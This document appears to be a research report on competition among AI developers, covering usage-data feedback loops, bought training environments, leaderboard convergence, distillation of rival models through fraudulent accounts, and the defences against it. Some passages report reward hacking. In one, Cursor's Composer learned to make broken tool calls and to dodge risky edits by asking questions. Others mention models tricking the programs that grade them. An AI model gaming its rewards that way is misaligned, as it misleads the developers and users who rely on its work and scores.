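Coding tools provide some of the most direct evidence that usage data helps. Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next change. The company records which suggestions programmers accept, and it reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. It also reports that a new version trained on these records made 21% fewer suggestions, and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If Tab had as many opportunities to make suggestions as before, programmers accepted about the same number in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model mostly learned when not to suggest anything.

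Cursor does something similar with Composer, a model that writes and edits code on its own. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns people's reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it. In a test with real users, the improved model's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, but a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day might accumulate many of them.

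The rewards can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Composer later began to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work.

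*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published account of such a loop. It describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, Meta released eight versions and tested each on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven increased engagement, and the largest gain in depth of engagement was 19.4%. Engagement measures how much people use the characters, so these results give little evidence about whether the model became more capable at anything else.

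The exception was version 12, for which the depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. Meta trains its chat models using reward models, which predict which of two replies people will prefer. In 70.7% of comparisons, the one trained on user traffic predicted that people would prefer version 12's reply to its predecessor's. Meta had optimised so hard for these predictions that they stopped being reliable. It now tries to keep the predicted win rate below 65%, which limits how much it can gain from one round of data.

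Meta also needed fresh data each time. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply 72.5% of the time on September's data but only 57.2% of the time on October's, where guessing would get 50%. It did about as well in November and December as in October, so the drop may come from differences between batches rather than from the data gradually going out of date. Either way, a rival that obtained last year's records would probably gain less from them than Meta did.

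Meta got most of its training signal from trained annotators who compared replies, because users' reactions were too noisy. It tried five kinds of reaction and kept two, which it used only to select training examples. Any developer can hire annotators, but Meta's annotators worked partly on conversations from its own apps, which rivals can't buy.

Privacy terms also limit the loop. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company trains on the prompts, outputs and code of people with individual subscriptions to Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. Business and enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub had already found that training on data from Microsoft employees made users accept more suggestions. A developer that sells mainly to companies might therefore have plenty of usage but few records it can train on, and so a low η in the equation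 above.

Old records may also be the wrong kind of data. Hagiu and Wright give the example of x.ai, a company whose agent arranged meetings by email. Google had enormous amounts of email and calendar data, but x.ai's founder argued that none of it showed how people respond to an agent. Developers whose agents are already in use collect this data first.

Better training methods might reduce how much data developers need, which seems likely to help followers. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) argues that these methods could help leaders even more, because companies with a lot of data usually also have more of the other assets that make a better model valuable.

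### Environments for sale

Agents also practise in training environments, such as a copy of a website where the model attempts tasks and a program checks the results. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and start-ups that build environments. They found rapid growth in environments for office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. They also cite a news report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

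An environment is a lasting asset. SemiAnalysis reports that a simulated website often costs about $20,000, that OpenAI has bought hundreds, and that developers reuse them for later models. Developers also keep the logs of earlier attempts as training data.

But a developer can't rely on environments for a lasting lead if it buys them from outside suppliers, who can sell the same ones to its rivals unless a contract forbids it. At $20,000 each, 500 simulated websites would cost $10 million, which many followers could afford. Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks by building environments that closely resemble the tests.

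The leader still has some advantages. It keeps the logs of its own models, and it learns from its customers' complaints which environments to order next. Good environments are also hard to buy, since Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about models learning to trick the program that grades their work. A leader that has already found and fixed the faults that allow this has better environments than a rival that has just bought the originals.

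A specialist with these assets can get close to the frontier in one field by building on someone else's model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and trained it on harder tasks in more complex environments. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. It isn't clear how much the private user data contributed, because Cursor also trained the model further on a large collection of code.

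### From a better model to revenue

Anthropic is the strongest case for the last part of the loop. Cloutier and colleagues describe how it concentrated on coding while OpenAI and Google competed for the best reasoning scores. Since it released its coding agent, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025, Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

Part of that came from the product around the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, but Anthropic had better software for running agents, so users didn't find GPT-5.2 better to work with. A developer with a slightly weaker model can therefore still get the users, the records and the revenue.

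Developers then spend this revenue on compute, with diminishing returns. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, having twice as much as a rival amounts to a lead of about three months. A follower with rich investors or a profitable parent company can also spend more than its models earn, which weakens the link between having the best model and having the most to spend.

So far the loop hasn't produced a single winner. *State of AI* (2026) found that no model dominates on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. Open-weight models sometimes handled over 30% of the tokens, even though OpenAI's and Anthropic's models led in many programming and knowledge tasks. If users divide their work among several models, several developers collect useful records.

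### Equally strong at different things

Two rivals can have the same overall ability but be good at different things. Usage data tends to preserve these differences, because each developer learns mostly about the work its own customers bring. Specialising can also weaken a model's other abilities. By its seventh version, Meta's chat model scored 50.5% on a test of hard mathematics, while the Llama model it came from scored 68.0%. On a programming test, the scores were 66.6% and 86.0%.

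Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, ask when competition makes rivals alike. They treat it as a contest in which each developer divides its investment among several fields. The payoff to developer i is

u_i = average over rivals j of Σ_k w_k σ(F_i(x_i)_k − F_j(x_j)_k) − c(total investment)

Here x_i is developer i's investment in each field, and its production function F_i turns that investment into ability. The S-shaped curve σ converts a lead in field k into a chance of winning a comparison, as Elo ratings do. The weight w_k is how much field k counts, and c is the cost. An equilibrium is a set of investments at which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

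If two developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they make the same investments. They face the same costs and rivals, so the best choice for one is also best for the other. Raman and colleagues prove that nearly identical production functions lead to nearly identical profiles, as long as small differences between developers don't cause large changes in what they invest.

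#### Two developers, two fields

Comparative advantage can keep rival agents' capabilities different. In Raman and colleagues' example, two fields count equally, and investing I units in a field produces an ability of a × ln(1 + I). The factor a is 1 in a developer's own field and 1/4 in the other. Each unit of investment costs 1/18.

Suppose the fields are coding and maths, and developer A invests one unit in coding while developer B invests one unit in maths. Each leads its own field by ln 2, which gives it a two-thirds chance of winning there. Investing a little more in its own field would raise a developer's overall win rate by 1/18 per unit, which only just covers the cost. Investing in the other field would raise it by 1/36 per unit, half the cost. Neither developer has a reason to change, so they stay specialised.

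Both developers win half of their comparisons overall, so their levels are equal, but A wins twice as often as B in coding and half as often in maths. Specialising also saves them money. If both had a factor of 1 in both fields, there would be an equilibrium in which each invested 1.25 units in each field and still won half the time, but at 2.5 times the cost. Complete specialisation remains stable in this example as long as the factor in the other field is no more than 1/2.

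A leaderboard can still draw developers with different production functions towards the same strengths. In another of Raman and colleagues' examples, two developers invest in entirely different things, but both end up strong in the field that counts for 65% of the score and weak in the other.

#### When gaps close

To study levels over time, Raman and colleagues let developers invest repeatedly. The gaps in every field shrink to nothing if returns to investment diminish towards zero and the developers that are behind keep improving in proportion to how far behind they are. The second condition holds if, among other things, a developer that trails in a field still has ways to improve there, and has more of them the further behind it is.

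Both conditions are necessary to the argument. If a follower closes a quarter of the gap each period, before counting the leader's progress, and the leader improves by 10 points a period, the gap settles at 40 points. It disappears only if the leader's improvements shrink to zero.

In the model they fade, because the prize for winning is fixed and nobody spends more than the prize is worth in any period. Real developers have multiplied their spending year after year, which can keep the leader improving steadily despite diminishing returns. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect convergence once spending levels off, but a weaker one while spending is growing this fast.

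#### Evidence from the leaderboard

Raman and colleagues compare the model with ratings from LM Arena, where people see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Their data cover 422 AI models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They use eight categories, including coding, maths and creative writing.

A developer's profile shows where its best model does better or worse than expected, given the model's overall strength and the difficulty of each category. Google and Meta are relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, and relatively weak in coding and maths. OpenAI and Anthropic are relatively strong at following instructions and handling long requests.

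Some of these specialities last. Of 104 developer-category pairs, 29 stayed on the same side of zero in every quarter. If the signs had been random each quarter, fewer than one would have done so. However, a developer that goes several quarters without a better model keeps the same profile, so not all 29 pairs show that a speciality survived new releases. The differences in profile grew at first but have since shrunk.

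Raman and colleagues then look at 106 cases in which one of 12 developers replaced its best model. For every 10 points further the old model was behind the best rival in a category, the new one improved by 4.8 points more. Larger gaps went with larger improvements for 10 of the 12 developers, and the relationship was stronger in 2026 than in 2025.

The analysis allows each developer its own usual rate of improvement in each category, so it mostly measures what happens when a gap is unusually large for that developer. A developer can keep a lasting speciality even though unusual weaknesses tend to disappear with the next model. The result therefore doesn't mean that each release closes half the gap.

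Some of the effect could be regression to the mean. If a model gets unlucky votes in maths, its gap looks too large, and its successor then seems to improve a lot. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, which lowered the estimate only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models on each. Chance alone produced a slope of about 0.10, much less than 0.48, though these votes came from only four months and three of the eight categories.

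The correction removes luck in the voting, but a developer might also have bad luck in training, build a model that really is weak at maths, and do better next time without any pressure from rivals. A stronger rival didn't predict a stronger new model once Raman and colleagues took the old model's ability into account. They don't claim that competition or leaderboards caused the improvements.

The overall levels have moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over lower-ranked models fell sharply:

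| Rank of the other model | Fall in the leader's margin |
|---|---|
| 10th | 53% |
| 20th | 61% |
| 50th | 66% |

Developers often have several models on the list, so the top ten may include close relatives of the leader. A longer list also brings the 50th model closer to the top, even if no developer catches up. The number of separate developers within 100 points of the leader is better evidence of convergence, and it rose 2.4-fold. A model within that range wins more than a third of its comparisons with the leader.

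LM Arena ratings measure what people prefer, and voters may not notice differences that matter in hard or lengthy work. Convergence in these ratings is therefore only weak evidence that agents' capabilities are converging.

People's choices of model have also become more varied. Raman and colleagues measured how evenly OpenRouter's users spread their tokens across developers, and found that the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Both trends are evidence against a winner-take-all data loop, though OpenRouter handles only part of the market and sometimes chooses the model for the user.

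### Strength depends on the task

If rivals keep different specialities, their relative strength depends on what they are competing for. In the two-developer example, A wins two thirds of coding contests and one third of maths contests. A is therefore stronger when they compete for a contract that is all coding, but the two are equal when the work is half coding and half maths.

Private information can create even narrower specialities. Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning that improves a product for all customers from learning that helps only the customer it came from. An agent that has kept a company's accounts for a year may know its suppliers, habits and past mistakes. A rival would have to learn all this, even if it ran on the same weights. This gives the first agent a strong advantage with that company, but none in competing for new clients.

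Relative strength can also shift when neither agent improves. Suppose A is better at coding and B is better at maths, and they agree to divide a market equally because half of the work is coding and half is maths. If coding grows to 80% of the work, A would win 60% of the market in open competition, so it has reason to ask for a larger share.

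## Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can keep its data and weights private, but once it sells access to a model, rivals can learn from the model's replies. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. A company that is behind can also distill a leader's model, and in 2026 American developers and the US government accused several of China's leading AI companies of doing so on an enormous scale.

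### How a student learns from a teacher

DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models of its own. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), R1 wrote long solutions to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek discarded the solutions with wrong answers and trained the smaller models to reproduce the rest token by token. After training on 800,000 examples, one small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to a study cited by Hindustan Times.

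A student model learns more from worked solutions than from bare answers. If it sees only a question and the answer "204", it has to get from one to the other in a single step, and it may just memorise the pair. A 5,000-token solution turns the same problem into 5,000 small predictions. Each follows fairly naturally from the text before it, and many of the methods, such as trying a simple case first, are useful on other problems. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling transcripts of a model's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for this purpose.

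Somebody first has to find these solutions, though, and that is expensive. Leading developers increasingly do it by reinforcement learning. In the method that DeepSeek sets out in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model attempts each problem 16 times. Leaving aside a second reward for formatting, an attempt earns a reward r if its final answer is correct, whatever the reasoning. DeepSeek then compares it with the other attempts:

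A = (r − average of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while a weaker model that solves it 0.1% of the time has less than a 2% chance. But the weaker model can still learn from a solution a stronger one has found. This may be why DeepSeek's students did better than the small models it tried to train directly by reinforcement learning, a result that *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports.

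Copying also takes less computation. R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition. This took about 5.3 million attempts (10,400 rounds of 512), each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to twice that later. DeepSeek trained its small student models with two or three passes over 800,000 finished examples. A student's developer doesn't have to repeat the teacher's failed attempts or failed training runs.

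According to the Hindustan Times, American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A growing share of leading companies' compute therefore goes toward skills that followers can partly copy by training on the leaders' outputs.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month, and Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models, according to Fox News. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers.

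| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
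| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |

There is no count for the seventh company, SenseTime, either. The totals are hard to compare because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's 12 million exchanges took place over two weeks. Alibaba's total is more than 12 times as large, but its daily average is only about twice DeepSeek's.

Alibaba's total is also about 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its small models, but an exchange isn't the same as a training example. An agent working on one piece of software may send hundreds of requests. According to Anthropic, the companies also used Claude to grade answers, clean data they had already collected, write practice tasks and help build their training software. Most of Z.ai's traffic over one ten-day period was for cleaning data. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and presented the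 replies as their own models' work. Much of this would help a follower, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model learned.

The campaigns could adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Also in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (the American agencies for electronic intelligence, cybersecurity and federal policing) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They named six companies, traced their distillation campaigns back to at least late 2024, and concluded that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement.

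They based that conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak evidence, because the amount of data a company collects doesn't show how much its models improved. It is also puzzling that the agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 to train later updates that kept the old names.

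#### Who is making the claims?

Nearly all these figures come from interested parties. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports export controls on chips. In February it argued that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on copied capabilities, and so is not evidence that the controls have failed. Anthropic has the logs and says it is highly confident about which companies were responsible, but no outsider has verified the counts. The US government has its own interest in the race with China. Anthropic told Fox News in February that it had no evidence that the Chinese government coordinated the copying, while the agencies think that government probably knew about it.

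The accused companies have said little publicly about the specific charges. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published its story, and Z.ai did not immediately reply to Reuters in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. But Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese developers dispute the wider claim that distillation explains their progress.

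China's government rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). In private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) argues that an April White House memo on distillation was partly an attempt to keep AI competition aligned with American interests.

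Critics in the West add that American companies are in no position to complain. Tom's Hardware says that OpenAI and Anthropic arguably trained on illicit material themselves, such as pirated books. It also cites a claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for one of its models. These objections are about whether distillation is fair, which doesn't affect how useful it is to a follower.

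### How much of the gap it closes

Even Anthropic can't say precisely how much the Chinese models gained. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Fox News only that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial". Anthropic says that in its own experiments, training on fewer exchanges than the companies had collected greatly improved coding, reasoning and tool use, but it gives no figures.

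Others have tried to estimate how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation. Hindustan Times puts the current lag at three to six months and reports that Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks it could almost double. The Institute for Progress, as described earlier, credits distillation with closing about half the gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a similar pair of figures, but they cover all the ways of following a leader combined.

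| Estimate | Lag now | Lag without help | Help that is taken away | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saif Khan | 3 to 6 months | Almost double | Distillation | An expert's judgement |
| Institute for Progress | About half of 13 months | About 13 months | Distillation | The lag that compute alone would predict, compared with the actual one |
| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 months | 13 to 14 months | All fast-following | A synthesis of earlier work, including the Institute for Progress estimate |

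The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they aren't independent and don't measure the same thing. If all forms of fast-following together account for about seven months, distillation alone should account for less, unless the other forms contribute nothing. The Institute for Progress figure also depends on its uncertain 13-month prediction.

The history of the gap doesn't settle whether copying narrows it. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP, an American think tank, tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its figures, read by eye from a chart, show the gap falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025. The American agencies trace the campaigns back only to late 2024, after most of the narrowing had happened. The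 gap then widened in 2025, when they say the copying was well under way.

If distillation were the main force behind Chinese progress, the pattern would probably be closer to the reverse. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened even more in 2025 without distillation. SCSP warns that these scores can't be used to separate gains due to distillation from those due to Chinese companies' own engineering.

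AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese developers lead the world in research on making models more efficient, citing DeepSeek's redesign of the attention mechanism, a central part of language models. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is evidence that their training data included American models' outputs, but it doesn't show how much they learned from them. Some of those outputs are on the open web, so any developer could collect them by accident.

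ByteDance, which owns TikTok, may provide the most useful evidence. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models. He thought copying would at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. He also acknowledged that the decision was making ByteDance fall behind, according to Hindustan Times. A company with plenty of money and talent apparently found distillation hard to replace. But this is one founder's view of one company, and there is no figure for how far behind ByteDance has fallen.

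Together, this makes it plausible that distillation saves Chinese developers several months of development time, but there is little evidence that it saves as much as six.

### What a student can't copy

A student still needs a good base model, one that has already learned a great deal from ordinary text. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes training models on 6,000 worked solutions from QwQ, a reasoning model made by Alibaba. One of Alibaba's ordinary Qwen models became about as good at mathematics as QwQ, but Meta's Llama models got worse on every benchmark but one. Solutions from DeepSeek's R1 transferred better, so the choice of teacher matters too.

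The amount of data needed also seems to depend on what the student model has already learned. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) surveys models that learned mathematics from stronger ones. One used 3.2 million solutions and won a prize in a mathematics contest for AI. Another, s1-32B, used only 1,000 and outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview on competition problems. Since a thousand examples can hardly teach a model mathematics, s1-32B had probably learned most of what it needed beforehand, and the examples taught it to reason at greater length.

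Building that base and training a large student both take a lot of compute. The Reuters review in The Straits Times, which covers more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, concludes that distillation can't remove the need for advanced chips or reproduce a leading model's full abilities. Many of the projects it describes aim only to produce small, cheap models for industry. The White House conceded in April that copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026).

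Students also miss whatever the examples leave out. If a developer keeps only correct solutions, the student is trained on none of the problems the teacher couldn't solve. It also gets little practice at recovering from mistakes the teacher doesn't make, which could matter a lot for agents on long tasks. The gains from distillation also vary with the type of work. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) compares 27 kinds of task and finds the largest average improvement, 63%, in complex mathematical computation.

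In Anthropic's experience, reasoning ability spreads further than one might expect. It reports that models trained on a rival's outputs can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if those outputs hardly mention these subjects. This could be right, because a general habit of careful reasoning helps with many tasks, although a model still has to learn specialised facts from some source.

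Distillers can only copy models they can access. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't sell to the general public. Distillers also can't access models that a developer hasn't released yet, though the developer's own researchers may already be using them. ChinaTalk considers a case where American companies hold back new models for an extra six months. If copying and similar methods save Chinese companies about six months, those companies would lose about as much time as the American ones, and the balance might hardly change.

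Agents acting on their own behalf usually have fewer ways to learn from a rival than companies do. An agent that bargains with a stronger rival sees the rival's offers but not the reasoning behind them, and most agents can't retrain their own weights. The agent could save the rival's successful moves in its notes and imitate them, which would help in similar situations but probably not elsewhere.

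### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic's recent defences concentrate on Claude's reasoning, the part that distillers value most. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic has also restricted how this reasoning can move between conversations and accounts, and uses automatic filters to block attempts to extract it. Since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

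On 12 October, Anthropic announced that distillers were getting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before. The figure is based on Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold. Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so the true fall is smaller if some distillers use methods it doesn't notice. The figure also covers only reasoning, while final answers, finished code and records of other people's conversations remain useful for training a student model.

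Even a 99% fall might leave many exchanges. It would cut Alibaba's 151 million to about 1.5 million, and a 90% fall would leave about 15 million. DeepSeek needed 800,000 examples for its small models, though a follower needs far more to approach the frontier.

The defences might cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue, Hindustan Times reports, which would be more than $3 billion a year on annualised revenue above $65 billion. Some of the revenue at stake came from the distillers themselves. Some legitimate developers also had to rewrite their software, and the filters sometimes block harmless requests, though Anthropic puts the error rate below 0.1%.

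Customers trust a company less when it hides its defences from them. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June with hidden safeguards and apologised within days. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that invisible safeguards were quicker to build and could be narrower, but that users should know what restrictions apply to them. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI nonetheless recommended that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil a student model's training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

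Fable 5 also shows that defences are hard to judge early on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in June that Chinese developers might find it nearly impossible to use the model to speed up their own work, according to The Next Web (2026). Three months later, the agencies reported that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, so if the agencies are right, the restrictions failed within that time.

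In another case, Anthropic reports, Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker than Fable's. One leading company's defences may therefore achieve little while its competitors sell models that are almost as good but less protected.

It is too early to tell whether the October measures have slowed followers down. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with the loss of visible reasoning, and Chinese models were well behind on the Artificial Analysis index in late November. But the index had just changed its method, and Chinese models released by then probably learned largely from data their developers had collected before October. With later models, it will be hard to separate the effect of the measures from that of the new American rule on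 rented chips, which came into force only weeks afterwards.

Comparing Z.ai with ByteDance could help separate the effect of losing copied data from the effect of the chip rule. ByteDance says it stopped copying before the defences arrived, but it still wants Nvidia chips. If Z.ai loses ground to ByteDance in 2027, the loss of copied data will be a likely reason, provided the chip rule affects both companies about equally. If both fall further behind American companies by similar amounts, the chip rule will be the more likely cause.

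## Published research, open weights, moving staff and theft

Followers can also learn from a leader's published papers, released weights and former employees, or by stealing what it keeps secret. Papers and employees mostly pass on methods, which a follower still has to turn into a model, whereas weights are a finished model that anyone with enough chips can run.

### How reasoning models spread

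The history of reasoning models shows how much a follower can gain from a leader that reveals very little. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published with o1-preview on 12 September 2024, reported that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training data or the full chains of thought.

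DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the December version of o1, but was about four points behind on hard science questions. Cloutier and colleagues, using a different set of reasoning tests, still found a gap of 12.1 points.

DeepSeek knew that o1 worked but had to find out how to build something like it. Its paper credits o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, and describes how to do this well as an open question. DeepSeek tried and dropped two of the methods that other researchers had proposed:

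- Process rewards, in which a second model grades each step of a solution. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and hard to grade one reliably, and models learn to exploit the grader.
- Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and had worked well for the game of Go. Text offers far more possible next moves than a board does, and DeepSeek struggled to train a model that could judge which ones were promising.

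DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method, rewarding correct final answers. OpenAI's earlier publications wouldn't have led it directly to that method. Cloutier and colleagues count OpenAI's paper on process rewards and its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown among the public signs that the company was working on reasoning. Those signs revealed the goal, but process rewards did not work for DeepSeek.

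A developer gains from knowing that a rival has made something work, and gains more from a hint about how. Suppose there are ten plausible approaches, each costs $10 million to test, and the developer sees only a 20% chance that any of them works. It might never start, because it could spend $100 million and find nothing. If a rival then succeeds with one of the ten, the developer knows that one of them works and needs between five and six attempts on average to find it. If the rival also mentions using reinforcement learning, and only three of the ten approaches use it, the average falls to two. With a full recipe, the developer needs only one attempt.

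#### Did DeepSeek copy o1?

Within days of R1's release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. He did not detail the evidence, according to Fortune (2025).

During R1's peer review at *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers denied training it on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They acknowledged that R1's base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contain AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't been trained on OpenAI's examples, but that other groups' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested the method was good enough without them.

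DeepSeek's publications support Tunstall on the method. In February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, DeepSeek described the formula it later used to score R1's attempts. The origin of the training data is less clear. DeepSeek started R1's training with thousands of worked solutions, and one of the ways it explored for collecting them was to prompt models that the paper doesn't name. But R1-Zero, which used none of these solutions, scored 71.0% on the mathematics competition in the January paper, against 74.4% for an o1 model from September, so copied solutions probably can't explain most of the result. DeepSeek seems to have found its own way to something it already knew was possible, so its discovery wasn't fully independent.

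#### What a recipe leaves out

A rival that knows the training method still needs a strong base model. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone on a smaller model from Alibaba, for more than 10,000 training steps, the resulting model scored 47.0% on the same competition, 24 points below R1-Zero. For a developer that already has a good base model, the remaining cost can be small. According to Scientific American, training R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for its base model. These figures are for training and don't measure the cost of discovering the method.

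DeepSeek then published both its method and its failed attempts, so later followers didn't have to repeat the search. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might in some way have inspired almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models. The leading American labs could read the paper too, so a follower that publishes its methods helps other followers more reliably than it narrows the gap with the frontier.

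### Leading companies publish less

The most important transfer of this kind came from Google, whose 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* set out the transformer, the design on which OpenAI built its GPT models. Google began to restrict publication after ChatGPT appeared. By 2023 its researchers could release AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its own products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the same year that his company had been wrong to share its research so openly. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that top AI companies were telling staff to keep their work secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing altogether.

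Later data suggest that this has continued. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code and the sizes of their models and datasets. (Roughly) Daily quotes an article on a July 2026 preprint, which found that private AI companies worth more than $1 billion produced one in 1,000 AI papers in 2025. That count leaves out listed companies such as Google.

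The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about their models, fell from an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford University (2025) cautions that the criteria changed between the two editions. Rankings are less sensitive to a general tightening of the criteria, and they shifted too. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI from second to second-last. But much of what companies stopped disclosing would be of little use to a rival. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes, for example, that OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025.

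The total number of AI papers keeps growing, so it is mainly the leading developers that now share less of their research. Chinese developers still publish a lot, and Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, describes them as building deliberately on one another's ideas. He thinks this lets them agree on standards and spread breakthroughs faster than American companies can. But followers that share everything with one another can still lack the leader's latest discoveries.

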